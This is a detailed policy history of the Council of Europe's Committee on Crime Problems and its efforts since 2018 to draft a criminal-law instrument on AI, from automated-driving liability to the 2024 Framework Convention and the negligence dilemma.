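# Artificial intelligence and criminal law at the Council of Europe: the Committee on Crime Problems (CDPC) and the general AI treaty

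## The committees and the first case for a criminal-law instrument, 2018–2020

Since 2018 the European Committee on Crime Problems (CDPC), a standing committee of the Council of Europe, has worked on two questions about artificial intelligence (AI) and criminal law: who should be punished when an AI system injures or kills someone, and how the law should deal with people who use AI systems to commit crimes. Meanwhile, other committees prepared a general AI treaty, the Framework Convention, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024.

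### The organisation and its committees

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, is an international organisation for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 47 member states until it expelled Russia in March 2022, and now has 46. It is separate from the European Union, although every EU state belongs to it. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. The Committee of Ministers, its decision-making body, represents the member states' governments, sets the tasks of the expert committees and adopts the texts they draft.

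Those texts are mainly conventions and recommendations. A convention is a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it, and a government that voted for it need not ratify it. A recommendation of the Committee of Ministers is non-binding guidance to all member states and needs no ratification. The difference matters in criminal law because a convention can oblige states to make certain conduct an offence and to help one another prosecute it. The 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, does both.

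According to the Council of Europe's *AI and Criminal Law* (2020), the CDPC dates from 1958 and oversees the organisation's work on preventing and controlling crime. It proposes activities to the Committee of Ministers and drafts conventions, recommendations and reports. Most of its members come from national justice ministries and prosecution services.

The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) was a temporary body with a much wider subject. The Council of Europe approved its terms of reference on 11 September 2019. They required it to study the feasibility and possible content of a legal framework for the development, design and application of AI, based on the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These terms covered criminal law only by implication.

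### A project built on cars

By then the CDPC's own AI project was almost a year old. The committee had decided in 2017 to make the criminal-law problems of robotics and AI a priority. The Council of Europe (2018) set out the project in a concept paper dated 16 October, with a budget of about €765,000 and a term of two years. The question of blame had come up after several incidents with automated vehicles, in Europe and beyond. The paper's main example was from Arizona, where a self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian in March 2018 while a safety operator sat inside. It was not obvious whether the operator, the manufacturer or the authority that had permitted the test was to blame. The drafters accepted that existing criminal law copes with most new technology. They thought AI might be an exception, since a machine that learns and makes its own decisions could leave a "responsibility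 gap", meaning serious harm for which nobody is to blame under criminal law.

The plan had four steps: a questionnaire to member states, an international conference, a group of experts to draft an instrument, and a second conference to launch it. The first conference was supposed to conclude whether an instrument was needed, but the same paper already listed an international instrument as the project's overall outcome.

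On 28 November 2018 the CDPC held a thematic session on automated driving. Its special rapporteur was Sabine Gless, professor of criminal law at the University of Basel, and her closing remarks were more cautious than the concept paper. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on CDPC Work*, Gless (2018) held that legal tools to deal with AI were in principle already available, though existing models of liability might be inadequate. She pointed to tort, insurance and administrative law as alternatives to punishment. She also asked whether society could accept certain risks of self-driving cars without criminal liability, as it already does with human drivers. She proposed only that a group of experts survey the issues. The CDPC set up a working group of 15 state representatives, supported by scientific experts, with Gless as rapporteur.

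The group first met in Paris on 27 March 2019. *Working Paper II* (Gless, 2019), written for that meeting, listed three possible forms for the result: a protocol to an existing treaty such as the Budapest Convention, a new convention on AI and criminal law, or a recommendation or other soft-law text. Under Gless's timetable, the draft would be finished in the autumn of 2020.

The questionnaire went out in May 2019, with automated driving as its example. The Council of Europe's *Draft Questionnaire Concerning Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2019) asked why nobody can prosecute the robot if a lawfully authorised self-driving car runs over a child. The possible reasons listed were that it has no legal personality, cannot act in the sense of criminal law, or cannot be guilty. Other questions asked whether negligence requires that the harm was foreseeable, and what happens when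 a programmer and a supplier of map data may both have been careless but nobody can prove whose mistake killed a pedestrian.

Thirty-six of the 47 member states replied. The eleven that did not included the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Gless (2019), in *Assessment of the Answers to the Questionnaire on Artificial Intelligence*, found that only Austria, Germany, France and Switzerland had adopted or planned general rules on driving automation, though more states had rules for pilot tests. No state planned to make a robot a legal person. States rejected punishment without fault, even where they accepted strict liability for damages. They disagreed about "socially accepted risk", the idea that some useful activities may cause harm without anybody committing a crime. Some states recognised it, in some cases in their criminal codes, while others rejected it or did not apply it to traffic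 offences.

This last disagreement is fundamental to the project, because a death for which nobody goes to prison shows a gap in the law only if somebody should have gone. A state that accepts the risk may see the same result as the law working as intended.

The CDPC took up these findings at its plenary in December 2019, the month after CAHAI's first meeting. Plachta (2019), in *European Committee on Crime Problems Acts on Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation*, reports that Jan Kleijssen, the Council of Europe director responsible for the information society and action against crime, opened the session by stressing the importance of CAHAI's work. The CDPC nevertheless continued its own work and told the working group to study the scope and main elements of a future instrument on AI and criminal law, "preferably a convention".

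### The argument of the 2020 study

The Council of Europe (2020) issued the resulting feasibility study on 4 September. Its argument starts from the rule that a court can convict someone of negligence only if it finds that the person could have foreseen the risk of harm. People who use an AI system cannot foresee everything it may do, and even the designers of some systems cannot explain a result afterwards, which creates the responsibility gap.

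The working group then identified two tendencies in national law. In the first, the human driver keeps all the responsibility. Under Austrian rules, for example, a driver may transfer tasks to an authorised system but remains responsible at all times for resuming them. A driver who obeyed every rule may therefore be held responsible for a fault in the machine, which member states thought might be unfair.

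In the second, drivers may turn their attention away from the road, provided they use the system properly and are ready to take back control when prompted. Germany changed its traffic law in this direction in 2017. Here the working group found a legal vacuum on two points. A fatal accident may happen even if everyone has followed the rules. It is also unclear how careless a driver who misses a takeover request must be to deserve punishment, if the cause was too little time or technical knowledge.

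The study's account of France shows that a state can narrow the gap by itself. Under a French law of 2019 on road tests, the driver is free of criminal liability while the system is properly engaged, and becomes liable again once a set time has passed after a takeover request. While the driver is exempt, the holder of the test permit pays any fines and is criminally liable for unintentional injury if there was fault in the way the system was put into operation. An accident without any fault would still go unpunished, but in other cases French law names a responsible party. The gap therefore does not by itself prove the need for an international text. The working group acknowledged that criminal justice is a matter for each state, but gave three further reasons for such a text.

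The first was consistency across borders. Cars and people cross European frontiers easily, and the technology may not detect that the law has changed. Gless had given the example of a driver who has a stroke halfway across the bridge over the Rhine from Germany to France. The lane-keeping assistant steers the car perfectly on into France, where it hits a pedestrian. Rules on jurisdiction settle which country may prosecute, but not whether both countries regard the same conduct as criminal. The working group wanted a general framework within which states would write their own rules, without replacing national systems of liability.

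The second reason was legal certainty. With common rules, drivers, courts and manufacturers would know what the law required, and the industry would avoid incompatible national laws and slow case-by-case decisions. This is a fair point, but it is in tension with the promise to leave national systems alone, because the more freedom a framework gives states, the less certainty it offers a manufacturer that sells in many of them.

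The third reason, cooperation over evidence, seems the strongest, because no state can secure evidence from abroad by changing its own law alone. After a crash, the best evidence is often the car's own data, which a manufacturer or cloud company in another country may hold. Prosecutors need a way to obtain that data, and the defence needs a way to test it. The working group therefore considered compulsory recording devices, a duty on manufacturers to disclose codes, settings and training data, and limits on trade secrecy. Even here, though, the parties to the Budapest Convention were already negotiating a protocol on electronic evidence, and the working group recognised that any new rules would have to fit with it.

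The substantive proposals were tentative. States might agree on a special form of negligence, or on a level of harm or automation that triggers an investigation. They might create new offences, such as training a speed assistant so badly that it accelerates in a residential street. They would have to decide whether a producer or service provider could be criminally liable, for example for supplying wrong map data. The working group considered the parallel with corporate liability and found it imperfect, because in most countries a company is guilty only through the wrongdoing of a human who represents it, and that human link is missing when a machine acts by itself. The group also suggested licensing AI developers and allowing authorities to suspend a licence if a major criminal risk was discovered.

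The study also addressed the objection that the technology was too new to regulate. The working group replied that an early framework could guide the technology's development, that automated vehicles were already raising questions of criminal liability, and that an international text would take "at least several months" to prepare. The point about automated vehicles is the strongest of the three. The time estimate was far too optimistic, since the CDPC was still discussing draft offences in 2022. An early framework also has to be written before anyone knows which of its concepts will last. Criminal law is less able than other fields to deal with this problem through general wording, because the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishment without law, and people must be able to tell from an offence what it prohibits.

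The working group concluded that an international instrument was "highly desirable, and the wish of member States". The evidence for that wish is thin. None of the fourteen questions in the draft questionnaire asked whether states wanted an instrument. In her assessment, Gless inferred their interest from the high response rate and the detail of the replies, and the working group, rather than the states, agreed that an instrument should follow. The states appeared to agree that new regulation would be necessary, at the latest when cars drive themselves, but each state could introduce that regulation at home.

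### From cars to AI in general

The CDPC intended driving to serve as an example. In her working paper of March 2019, Gless asserted that "very similar issues" arise wherever people deploy AI, such as in robots that care for the elderly and software that assesses the risk posed by prisoners. The questionnaire did not test this claim, so the evidence behind the 2020 study comes almost entirely from road traffic.

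Part of the reasoning about cars does apply to other AI systems, because the problems of negligence and evidence are general. The study mentions a medical device that mistakes a malignant tumour for a benign one and fails to alert the doctor. As with the car, the user could not foresee this particular error, several companies may have contributed to it, and the evidence is in data the user does not control.

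The proposed solutions apply less well outside road traffic. Road traffic has a licensed driver, an approved vehicle, a detailed code of conduct and an industry scale of automation, and the law can use these to determine who was in charge at a given second. At level 3 of that scale, the driver need not watch the road but must respond to a takeover request. A hospital or a bank has no equivalent of that request. The argument from borders is also clearest for cars. Software crosses borders too, but any harm from a diagnostic device usually occurs in the country where the hospital is, under one criminal code.

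Gless noted that manufacturers normally "freeze" safety-relevant driving assistants before building them into a car model, so that the systems do not keep learning on public roads. The fear that a machine might change its behaviour after sale, which had helped to launch the project, therefore applies less to cars than to other uses of AI.

The driving example also shifted the inquiry towards accidents. The concept paper had predicted that some people would use AI to commit crimes, but a study of who is to blame for a crash is of little help with fraud or faked images, where the intent is plain and the difficulty is finding the culprit or defining the offence. The working group partly acknowledged the limits of its example, observing that states have no common definition of AI and that an instrument confined to driving could borrow the industry's technical standards.

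### What the CDPC left to others

The working group wanted to avoid encroaching on other bodies, and so it listed what a criminal-law instrument would not cover.

| Subject left out | Reason the working group gave |
|---|---|
| Civil and administrative liability | These are separate issues under a different legal framework. |
| Use of AI by armed forces | The criminal liability of citizens arises only in civilian uses. |
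| Legal personality for robots | No state was considering it, and guilt can ultimately attach only to a natural person. |
| AI in courts, policing, prisons and probation | Other bodies had the task of studying it. |
| Cybersecurity | The Cybercrime Convention Committee (T-CY), which oversees the Budapest Convention, already dealt with it. |

The reason given for leaving out military use is weak, since soldiers can commit crimes too, but the Council of Europe does not deal with military defence anyway. The working paper of March 2019 included prisons and policing among its areas of interest. They dropped out after the CDPC's bureau, its steering group, asked a different body in October 2019 to study AI in prison and probation services. The boundary with cybersecurity is unclear, because the working group's own examples of possible new offences include interfering with traffic by hacking.

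The working group set out precisely how work would be divided with the other bodies, but its list omits CAHAI, which had the broadest mandate. In a short section of the study, the working group quoted CAHAI's mandate and noted that CAHAI could not take a clear position on a binding instrument before November 2020. It also recorded that CAHAI was to consult the other committees working on AI, but did not say whether CAHAI or the CDPC would deal with criminal liability if CAHAI proposed a treaty.

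CAHAI's *Feasibility Study* for the Council of Europe, dated 17 December 2020, has 179 paragraphs but only one sentence about the CDPC. It says that the committee was studying AI and criminal law and "may propose the creation of a new specialised legal instrument". A footnote refers to the CDPC's study, but CAHAI did not discuss the arguments in it.

CAHAI's study mentions criminal liability only in passing. CAHAI suggested that states could impose "civil or criminal liability" when the design, development or use of AI infringes human rights, and that remedies for victims might include criminal law where appropriate. It did not discuss what kind of fault a crime would require or who should bear the blame. The study's "liability" section concerns product liability and claims for damages. CAHAI was more definite about deliberate crime. It said that criminals already made much use of AI for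 cybercrime, and that the Budapest Convention was "fully applicable" to what they did with it. If that is right, new criminal law is needed mainly for harm that nobody intended, which is also what the CDPC had examined.

CAHAI's proposal left a place for the CDPC. CAHAI recommended a general instrument of common principles, possibly a convention, along with binding or non-binding texts for particular sectors. A criminal-law instrument could be one of these sectoral texts, although CAHAI did not propose one. CAHAI had also faced the objection that it was too early to act, and answered it by proposing a framework convention, under which states would agree on broad principles first and could add detailed protocols later.

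The CDPC had not waited for this advice. Six weeks earlier, on 3 and 4 November 2020, it had met by video conference with the feasibility study before it, along with a Council of Europe parliamentary report and resolution on "autonomous" vehicles. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2020) does not mention the international conference that was meant to settle whether an instrument was needed. The CDPC decided to set up a working group to draft the instrument, and left its bureau to write a mandate for the Committee of Ministers to approve. It no longer stated a preference for a convention, and wrote that the form of the instrument "remains to be decided". It also narrowed the subject, suggesting that the text focus on vehicles and automated driving.

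## Drafting offences while the general treaty was being prepared, 2021–2022

The CDPC's bureau settled the mandate for the new group in March 2021, and the full committee approved it at the end of June. The group was a drafting committee on AI and criminal law, known by the abbreviation CDPC-AICL. According to the Council of Europe, the bureau appointed Jesper Hjortenberg of Denmark, then also chair of the CDPC, to lead the group and asked Gless to continue as scientific expert. At the June meeting, Kristian Bartholin, co-secretary of CAHAI, briefed the CDPC on CAHAI's plans.

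The Council of Europe's *Terms of Reference / Working methods* (2021), dated 16 September, sets out the group's tasks. The group had at most four two-day meetings to draft an instrument on AI and criminal law "related to vehicles and automated driving". The instrument had to cover the criminal liability of people who operate or provide AI systems, procedure and international cooperation, and prevention and monitoring. The group was first to advise the CDPC on the form of the instrument.

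The same terms required the group to take account of CAHAI's work on "the Council of Europe Framework Convention", although the Committee of Ministers had not yet decided that there would be one. CAHAI and the T-CY could each send one representative at their own expense, but only the member states could vote.

The Committee of Ministers gave a matching duty to CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which began work on 1 January 2022. Its mandate, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), gave it until 15 November 2023 to prepare a general legal instrument. The mandate also required it to coordinate with committees dealing with AI in their own fields and to give them guidance "in conformity with the legal framework under development". The specialised committees were therefore expected to follow the general text.

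Most of the recorded contact went through Bartholin, who was secretary first of CAHAI and then of the CAI, and spoke at both early meetings of CDPC-AICL. The CDPC could send a representative to the other committees, but the Council of Europe listed no name beside the CDPC for CAHAI's last plenary and recorded "No representative" for it at the CAI's first plenary in April 2022. The following month, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2022), the CAI's bureau made the exchange of information with other committees a standing item on the plenary agenda.

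### The first meeting, November 2021

CDPC-AICL first met on 15 and 16 November 2021, without anyone from the T-CY. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) shows that national law had changed a little since the 2020 feasibility study. Gless reported that only a few states had legislated on criminal accountability, while most saw a need for new rules within an international framework. A French expert, Bertille Dourthe, presented two ordinances of April 2021, in which France had legislated by itself on the two main subjects of the planned instrument. One sets out who is criminally liable when an automated vehicle is in use, and the other governs access to the vehicle's data after an accident and how that data is used in criminal proceedings.

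Hjortenberg favoured a convention limited to vehicles and automated driving. He argued that the subject concerned central questions of criminal law and that vehicles cross borders. Some delegations agreed. Others had doubts about a binding text and thought it too early to discuss the form, partly because the mandate of CAHAI's successor was still undecided. They objected mainly that the content was unclear, because questions of evidence were open, other organisations were working on the same subject, and states had not harmonised their traffic rules.

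The objection about the mandate soon became much weaker. According to the Council of Europe, the Committee of Ministers adopted the committees' mandates on 24 November, eight days after the meeting. The objection about content was more serious, because states can hardly agree on an offence of breaking the rules for automated driving if those rules differ between countries.

Without a consensus, the group reversed the order of its tasks to address content before form. Some delegations suggested defining the elements of a future instrument before drafting it, following CAHAI's method. Hjortenberg, Gless and the secretariat agreed to write a "framework document" on this model.

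### CAHAI's final proposal

CAHAI finished its own work two weeks later, unanimously adopting its final paper, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021). That paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), recommended a binding general treaty with stricter rules for riskier systems and the option of banning those that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. As in 2020, CAHAI left room for separate sectoral instruments.

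CAHAI proposed no criminal offences. The liability chapter of its paper covers only civil liability, and CAHAI expected existing national law to cover most cases. The parts of the paper closest to criminal justice are its discussion of safeguards for the use of AI by police and courts and its recommendation of mutual legal assistance between the parties. CAHAI suggested leaving deepfakes used to manipulate elections to sectoral instruments.

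CAHAI recommended that the treaty include provisions on the "robustness, safety and cybersecurity" of AI systems, and that it state basic principles rather than detailed technical requirements. The CDPC's drafters based offences on the first recommendation, but the second made those offences difficult to define.

### The framework document of April 2022

The Council of Europe's *Framework document* (2022), dated 28 April, is nine pages long and unfinished, with the preamble and the article on purposes left blank. Gless drafted it in the language of a convention, although the group had not chosen that form. Its articles would require each state party to create an offence or a power in its own law, so a defendant would face a charge under national law rather than under the instrument itself.

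CAHAI's influence is clear in the definitions, which cover five of the six terms that CAHAI wanted the general treaty to define. The five include "AI provider", meaning whoever develops a system or has one developed in order to put it into service, and "AI user", meaning whoever uses a system in their own name or under their own authority. These general terms are awkward to apply to cars, so in the driving articles Gless had to add in brackets that the "user" is the human who must respond to a takeover request.

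Articles 3 to 11 apply to AI systems of every kind. Article 3 would require states to deal with "accountability gaps" arising from autonomous systems, but gives no method. Under Article 4, a company would be liable if someone in a leading position committed an offence for its benefit, or if poor supervision by such a person allowed a subordinate to do so. This is the ordinary model of corporate liability, which the working group had found imperfect in 2020 because it requires a human wrongdoer. Article 6 would make imprisonment available for individuals and fines for companies. Articles 10 and 11 resemble existing offences in the Budapest Convention. They cover both seriously hindering an AI system by tampering with data and supplying AI systems designed mainly to commit the listed offences.

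Articles 12 to 19 concern driving. For manufacturers, the offences include breaking vehicle safety standards, withholding required information and infringing the conditions for approval of a vehicle type. For the person in charge of the car, they include using a vehicle that is not roadworthy, failing to act on a known risk of serious injury, and missing a takeover request because they are unfit or unprepared. Both could be guilty of failing to report a serious safety problem they knew about. Article 19 deals with hacking. An unnumbered heading in the middle of these articles, on the malicious use of AI for crime, has nothing under it except a query about relating it to the Budapest Convention.

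Most of these offences require intention or recklessness, which roughly means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and many apply whether or not anybody is hurt. This avoids part of the difficulty with negligence that prompted the project, because a prosecutor would have to show only that a manager knowingly broke a duty to monitor, test or report, not that the manager could have foreseen a particular crash. However, crashes in which nobody knowingly broke a duty would mostly remain unpunished, and the term "responsibility gap" originally referred to these cases. One possible exception is inadequate monitoring of automated vehicles, where the draft specifies no mental element and states could perhaps punish mere carelessness.

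The articles from 20 onwards deal with evidence and cooperation, and rely heavily on the Budapest Convention. Investigators could search AI systems and order people to hand over data, and states would have to make it possible to test whether that data was trustworthy. Under Article 22, which is more unusual, the provider and the user of an automated vehicle would receive a notice if the vehicle did something that would be an offence for a human driver. Article 24 would allow a person who received a notice to obtain the data needed for a defence. A state that extradites suspects or gives legal assistance only under a treaty could treat the instrument as that treaty.

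### Offences that depended on the CAI

Articles 7 to 9 would make criminal law depend directly on the general treaty. Article 7 would require states to punish intentional violations of "obligations under the Committee on Artificial Intelligence framework" concerning the safety, security and robustness of AI systems. It also lists failures for which an AI provider must face prosecution, including failure to monitor a system and respond to problems, investigate reported faults, immediately notify the authorities of defects, and recall a system for safety or security reasons.

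Article 8 applies the same rule to reckless violations, but its list is left blank. Article 9 covers damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data "in connection with" the same obligations. It does not specify which data, though safety records that a company had to keep are a plausible example. Under all three articles, a state could choose to punish only conduct that resulted in serious harm.

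This design would make contradictions between the two instruments unlikely, because the general treaty would define what a responsible developer must do and the criminal-law instrument would punish serious failures to do it. But those obligations did not yet exist. The CAI had held its first plenary three weeks before the date of the framework document, and at the end of May its secretariat did not expect to send states a draft before the end of June.

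Even a finished treaty might not have supplied usable obligations. Treaties bind states, so a company can normally violate a treaty obligation only after national law has imposed it on the company. The general principles that CAHAI recommended would also be a weak basis for a criminal charge. A legislature can use the principle that AI systems should be robust as a guide, but an engineer cannot tell from it when a known fault becomes a crime.

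### An illustration: the car that was not recalled

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer has sold cars with an automated driving system, and its engineers discover that the system often fails to detect cyclists at dusk. The head of product safety understands from the results that the system is unsafe, but decides against a recall because of the cost. Nobody has been hurt yet.

If the general treaty, through national law, obliged providers to keep their systems safe, Article 7 would require the state to have an offence covering this decision, because failure to recall is on its list. The prosecutor could act before an accident happened, unless the state had chosen to require serious harm. The company could also be liable, because a person with authority to take decisions on its behalf had acted for its benefit. Withholding the results from the authorities would be a further violation.

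If the test results were incomplete, and the head of safety recognised a serious risk but left the cars on the road, intention would be harder to prove. The state would then need its Article 8 offence of reckless violation. Because the list in Article 8 is blank, the legislature would have to infer from Article 7 that the offence was meant to cover a failure to recall.

Articles 7 and 8 each make it an offence to violate the general treaty's duties, so without those duties they would have almost no content. The list in Article 7 might not work on its own, since it only gives particular cases of the general rule. The drafters could have turned the list into independent duties, but that would have meant writing safety rules for the whole AI industry into a criminal-law text.

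Some of the driving offences would still apply to the manufacturer. Article 12 covers intentional breaches of vehicle safety standards that are likely to put a person at significant risk, as well as breaches of information duties and inadequate monitoring. Article 17 covers failure to report a serious safety problem. Neither article mentions recall, so a manufacturer that met the official standards, monitored its cars and reported the defect could refuse to recall them without clearly committing any offence in the draft. The ordinary law on causing death or injury would apply only once somebody had been hurt. The driving articles would not apply to a company selling defective diagnostic software to hospitals.

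### The decisions of June 2022

CDPC-AICL discussed the document in Paris on 1 and 2 June. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2022) shows that Bartholin again described the general treaty and stressed the need for clear definitions that other instruments could reuse. Several members also wanted the text to be consistent with the work of the CAI and the European Union.

They nevertheless agreed that the document should mention the CAI's future text only as a "simple reference" and should not in any case include its obligations. This removed the basis of Articles 7 to 9. The minutes give no reason. One possible explanation is that the general treaty would have left the offences little to enforce. According to the Council of Europe, members learned at the CDPC's plenary two weeks later that the treaty would contain broad principles and create no new rights or obligations. The group may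 equally have been unwilling to define crimes by a text that nobody had seen. The CDPC's prison experts coordinated with the treaty more loosely. They had planned to finish their own recommendation on AI at the end of 2023 so that its definitions could match the treaty's.

Several members also considered the whole chapter on offences too broad because, according to the minutes, it needed to reflect the group's restricted scope. Işıl Selen Denemeç, who headed Türkiye's delegation to the CAI, had reminded the meeting that the original subject was automated driving. The group discussed Articles 14 to 19 in detail and recognised their value.

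The third decision was to work towards a recommendation instead of a convention. Some states were reluctant to choose a convention, at least for the time being. The minutes do not explain why, but the uncertainties raised in November may still have worried them. The recorded argument for a recommendation was that it would guide states that had few rules of their own or were outside the European Union. The CDPC's mid-June record is more definite, noting "no support in the Committee" for a binding instrument, though it is unclear whether "the Committee" means the CDPC or its drafting group. The CAI had unanimously recommended a binding general treaty in April, so governments were not opposed to binding rules on AI as such.

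The change of form meant that the text could not serve as a treaty basis for extradition or legal assistance, because it would be only a recommendation. Cooperation over evidence had been the strongest argument for an international text in 2020. The limitation mattered less now because the new protocol to the Budapest Convention on electronic evidence had opened for signature in May 2022 and already had 24 signatories.

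Finally, the members proposed making CDPC-AICL a permanent working group that would meet once or twice a year, so that it could follow the technology and avoid producing an instrument that soon became obsolete. The CDPC recorded a different reason, that the implications of AI for criminal law "go far beyond the scope of automated driving vehicles". That reason is hard to reconcile with what several members of the group had said two weeks earlier, that the chapter on offences was too broad for the group's restricted scope. The CDPC did not decide at the plenary and put the proposal to its members by email.

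## The Framework Convention and what it left to criminal law, mid-2022 to mid-2025

The CAI finished the general treaty while the CDPC's plans were still unsettled. The Committee of Ministers had asked the CAI for a binding text consisting mainly of "general common principles" that would protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law without discouraging innovation. The ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, six months after the CAI's original deadline, and the first signatories signed it in Vilnius on 5 September. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations as observers, as did 68 representatives of civil society and industry. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it is the best guide to what the drafters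 meant.

### Duties for states

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) places its duties on "Each Party", meaning a state that has ratified it, or the European Union. It defines no crimes, sets no penalties and never mentions criminal liability. The explanatory report mentions criminal liability once, in a list of measures that a state may choose. The report's other references to crime mostly concern police work, the sexual exploitation of children and public awareness of criminal misuse. Six of the treaty's articles nevertheless bear on the CDPC's subject.

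Article 1 lets each state choose how to give effect to the treaty. States must "adopt or maintain" measures in proportion to the severity and likelihood of harm, and the word "maintain" allows them to rely on laws they already have. The drafters also accept court decisions, guidance and other non-binding measures. A state whose existing rules work well can therefore comply without creating new criminal offences.

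Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce results, such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions, that may affect the physical world or a virtual one. The CAI took the definition from the OECD, which had revised it in November 2023. The CDPC's working group had complained in 2020 that states had no common definition, and Article 2 gave them one. It is broad enough to cover both a spam filter and a self-driving car, so a legislature that used it in a criminal statute would probably need to narrow it. The drafters expressly allow states to make it more precise.

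Article 3 sets different rules for public and private activity. States must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, they need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each state must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary, according to the explanatory report. A state may change its declaration at any time. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the setting of the negotiations shaped how the treaty covers public authorities and private actors. The distinction matters for criminal law because most of the manufacturers and developers the CDPC had in mind are private companies.

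The same article excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, but it still covers ordinary police work. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Article 4 requires states to ensure that AI activities are consistent with their existing human-rights obligations, and Article 11 requires them to protect privacy and personal data. Article 9, which comes closest to the CDPC's original question, requires them to ensure "accountability and responsibility" when AI activities harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters explain that this calls for clear lines of responsibility and the ability to trace a decision back to specific people or organisations. Such tracing would help after a fatal crash in which several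 companies may share the fault. But a state may then respond with damages or an administrative penalty instead of prosecuting anyone.

The treaty adds little to cooperation between prosecutors. Article 25 provides for states to exchange information about the risks and benefits of AI, but not for extradition or help in collecting evidence. The preamble leaves room for a later criminal-law text, since it refers to possible "further instruments to address specific issues". An earlier Council of Europe draft referred to "binding or non-binding instruments" for specific sectors, but the final wording does not specify whether a later text should be binding.

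### Signatures and ratifications

In December 2026 the treaty is still not in force, because it needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe recorded 20 signatories at the CDPC's plenary in June, and Albania became the twenty-first on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a status list on a Dutch government website, still showed 21 signatories and one ratification.

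Fifteen of the convention's signatories are Council of Europe member states, none of them in the EU. The others are the EU itself, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states. The EU has ratified but is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even four ratifications in December 2026 would not bring it into force before 1 April 2027.

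The declarations on private actors already differ. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them. The EU has declared that it will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" without specifying them.

### A new task for the CDPC

By the autumn of 2024 the Committee of Ministers had given the CDPC the new task of drafting a "legal instrument on criminal liability related to the use of AI" by the end of 2025. The date of the instruction is uncertain, but the CDPC's programme runs in two-year periods, so the deadline suggests that the task came with its mandate for 2024 and 2025. The task was no longer limited to vehicles, in line with the CDPC's view in June 2022 that the subject went far beyond automated driving. A "legal instrument" could be either a convention or a recommendation.

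Before the November 2024 plenary, two independent experts, Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024), wrote *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems* to start the discussion. They presented it as a follow-up to the Framework Convention. Gless had advised the CDPC since 2018. Alfonso Peralta Gutiérrez is a judge and a member of the AI advisory board of the CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice. According to a note on the cover, the paper does not represent the position of the CDPC's secretariat or of the Council of Europe.

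The paper gives little detail about what the CDPC had done since June 2022. It says the working group on AI and criminal law did "preparatory work" but gives no dates or results, and it does not mention the offences that Gless had drafted in April 2022. The paper was meant to help states carry out Articles 1, 4, 9 and 11 of the treaty, and it uses the treaty's definition of an AI system.

### Four kinds of case

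Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez first consider people who use AI to commit familiar crimes, such as murder or theft. Existing law may already be enough, because the offender's intention is clear and the choice of tool rarely matters. States could still make the use of AI an aggravating circumstance.

Existing law may fall short when AI makes a new kind of harm possible, or lets offenders commit an old one on a much larger scale. Examples include sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of a real person), the use of AI to groom children under sixteen, and "Dark AI", meaning systems that people build specifically for hacking or other crimes. The two authors warn that one such system, working around the clock, could replace a whole criminal organisation and sell deepfakes or attacks on demand. They leave open whether states need new offences for those who supply or buy these services,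 or only longer sentences. They also suggest an exemption for dual-use technology. Some exemption seems necessary, because a program that finds security holes is as useful to a network's defenders as to its attackers.

In the third kind of case, which is close to the CDPC's original subject, someone uses an AI system in good faith and it still causes harm. For example, a chatbot makes up a defamatory claim, a self-driving car fails to recognise a sled crossing a highway, or a trading program manipulates a market by accident. States could agree on a threshold for criminal negligence, or on a narrow exemption from criminal liability that leaves civil and administrative liability in place.

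Finally, states might punish people who design, train or deploy AI systems in breach of the Framework Convention. This is the most ambitious suggestion in the paper and the hardest to put into practice.

The authors recommend proportionality for all four. Legislators might cover only the most serious crimes or only high-risk systems, so that fear of prosecution does not stifle development.

### The negligence dilemma

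Good-faith use leads to what Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez call the negligence dilemma. Someone who deploys an AI system can foresee that it may malfunction and hurt people, but not how. One could conclude that nobody is to blame because the system acted on its own, or that everybody involved should have foreseen every possible harm. The second conclusion would in practice mean strict criminal liability, that is, punishment without fault.

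The authors reject both conclusions. They compare the excuse that the machine acted on its own to that of a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. If the tiger kills people in the street, the manager cannot plead that tigers are wild and uncontrollable. They argue that the unpredictability of an AI system likewise creates the duty of care. They consider strict liability disproportionate, given how much individuals and society gain from AI. They suggest that states might limit criminal liability to people who fall short of state-of-the-art standards or fail to take reasonable measures against the risk.

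The tiger example answers the excuse but does not help much with harder cases. The law forbids releasing a tiger into a street, but it allows, and may even encourage, a company to sell an approved self-driving car. A closer comparison would be a zoo whose tiger escapes despite the best fence available. The manager knew the danger and took the precautions that anyone could reasonably expect. Many people would call that an accident, and the real dispute would be about how good the fence had to be.

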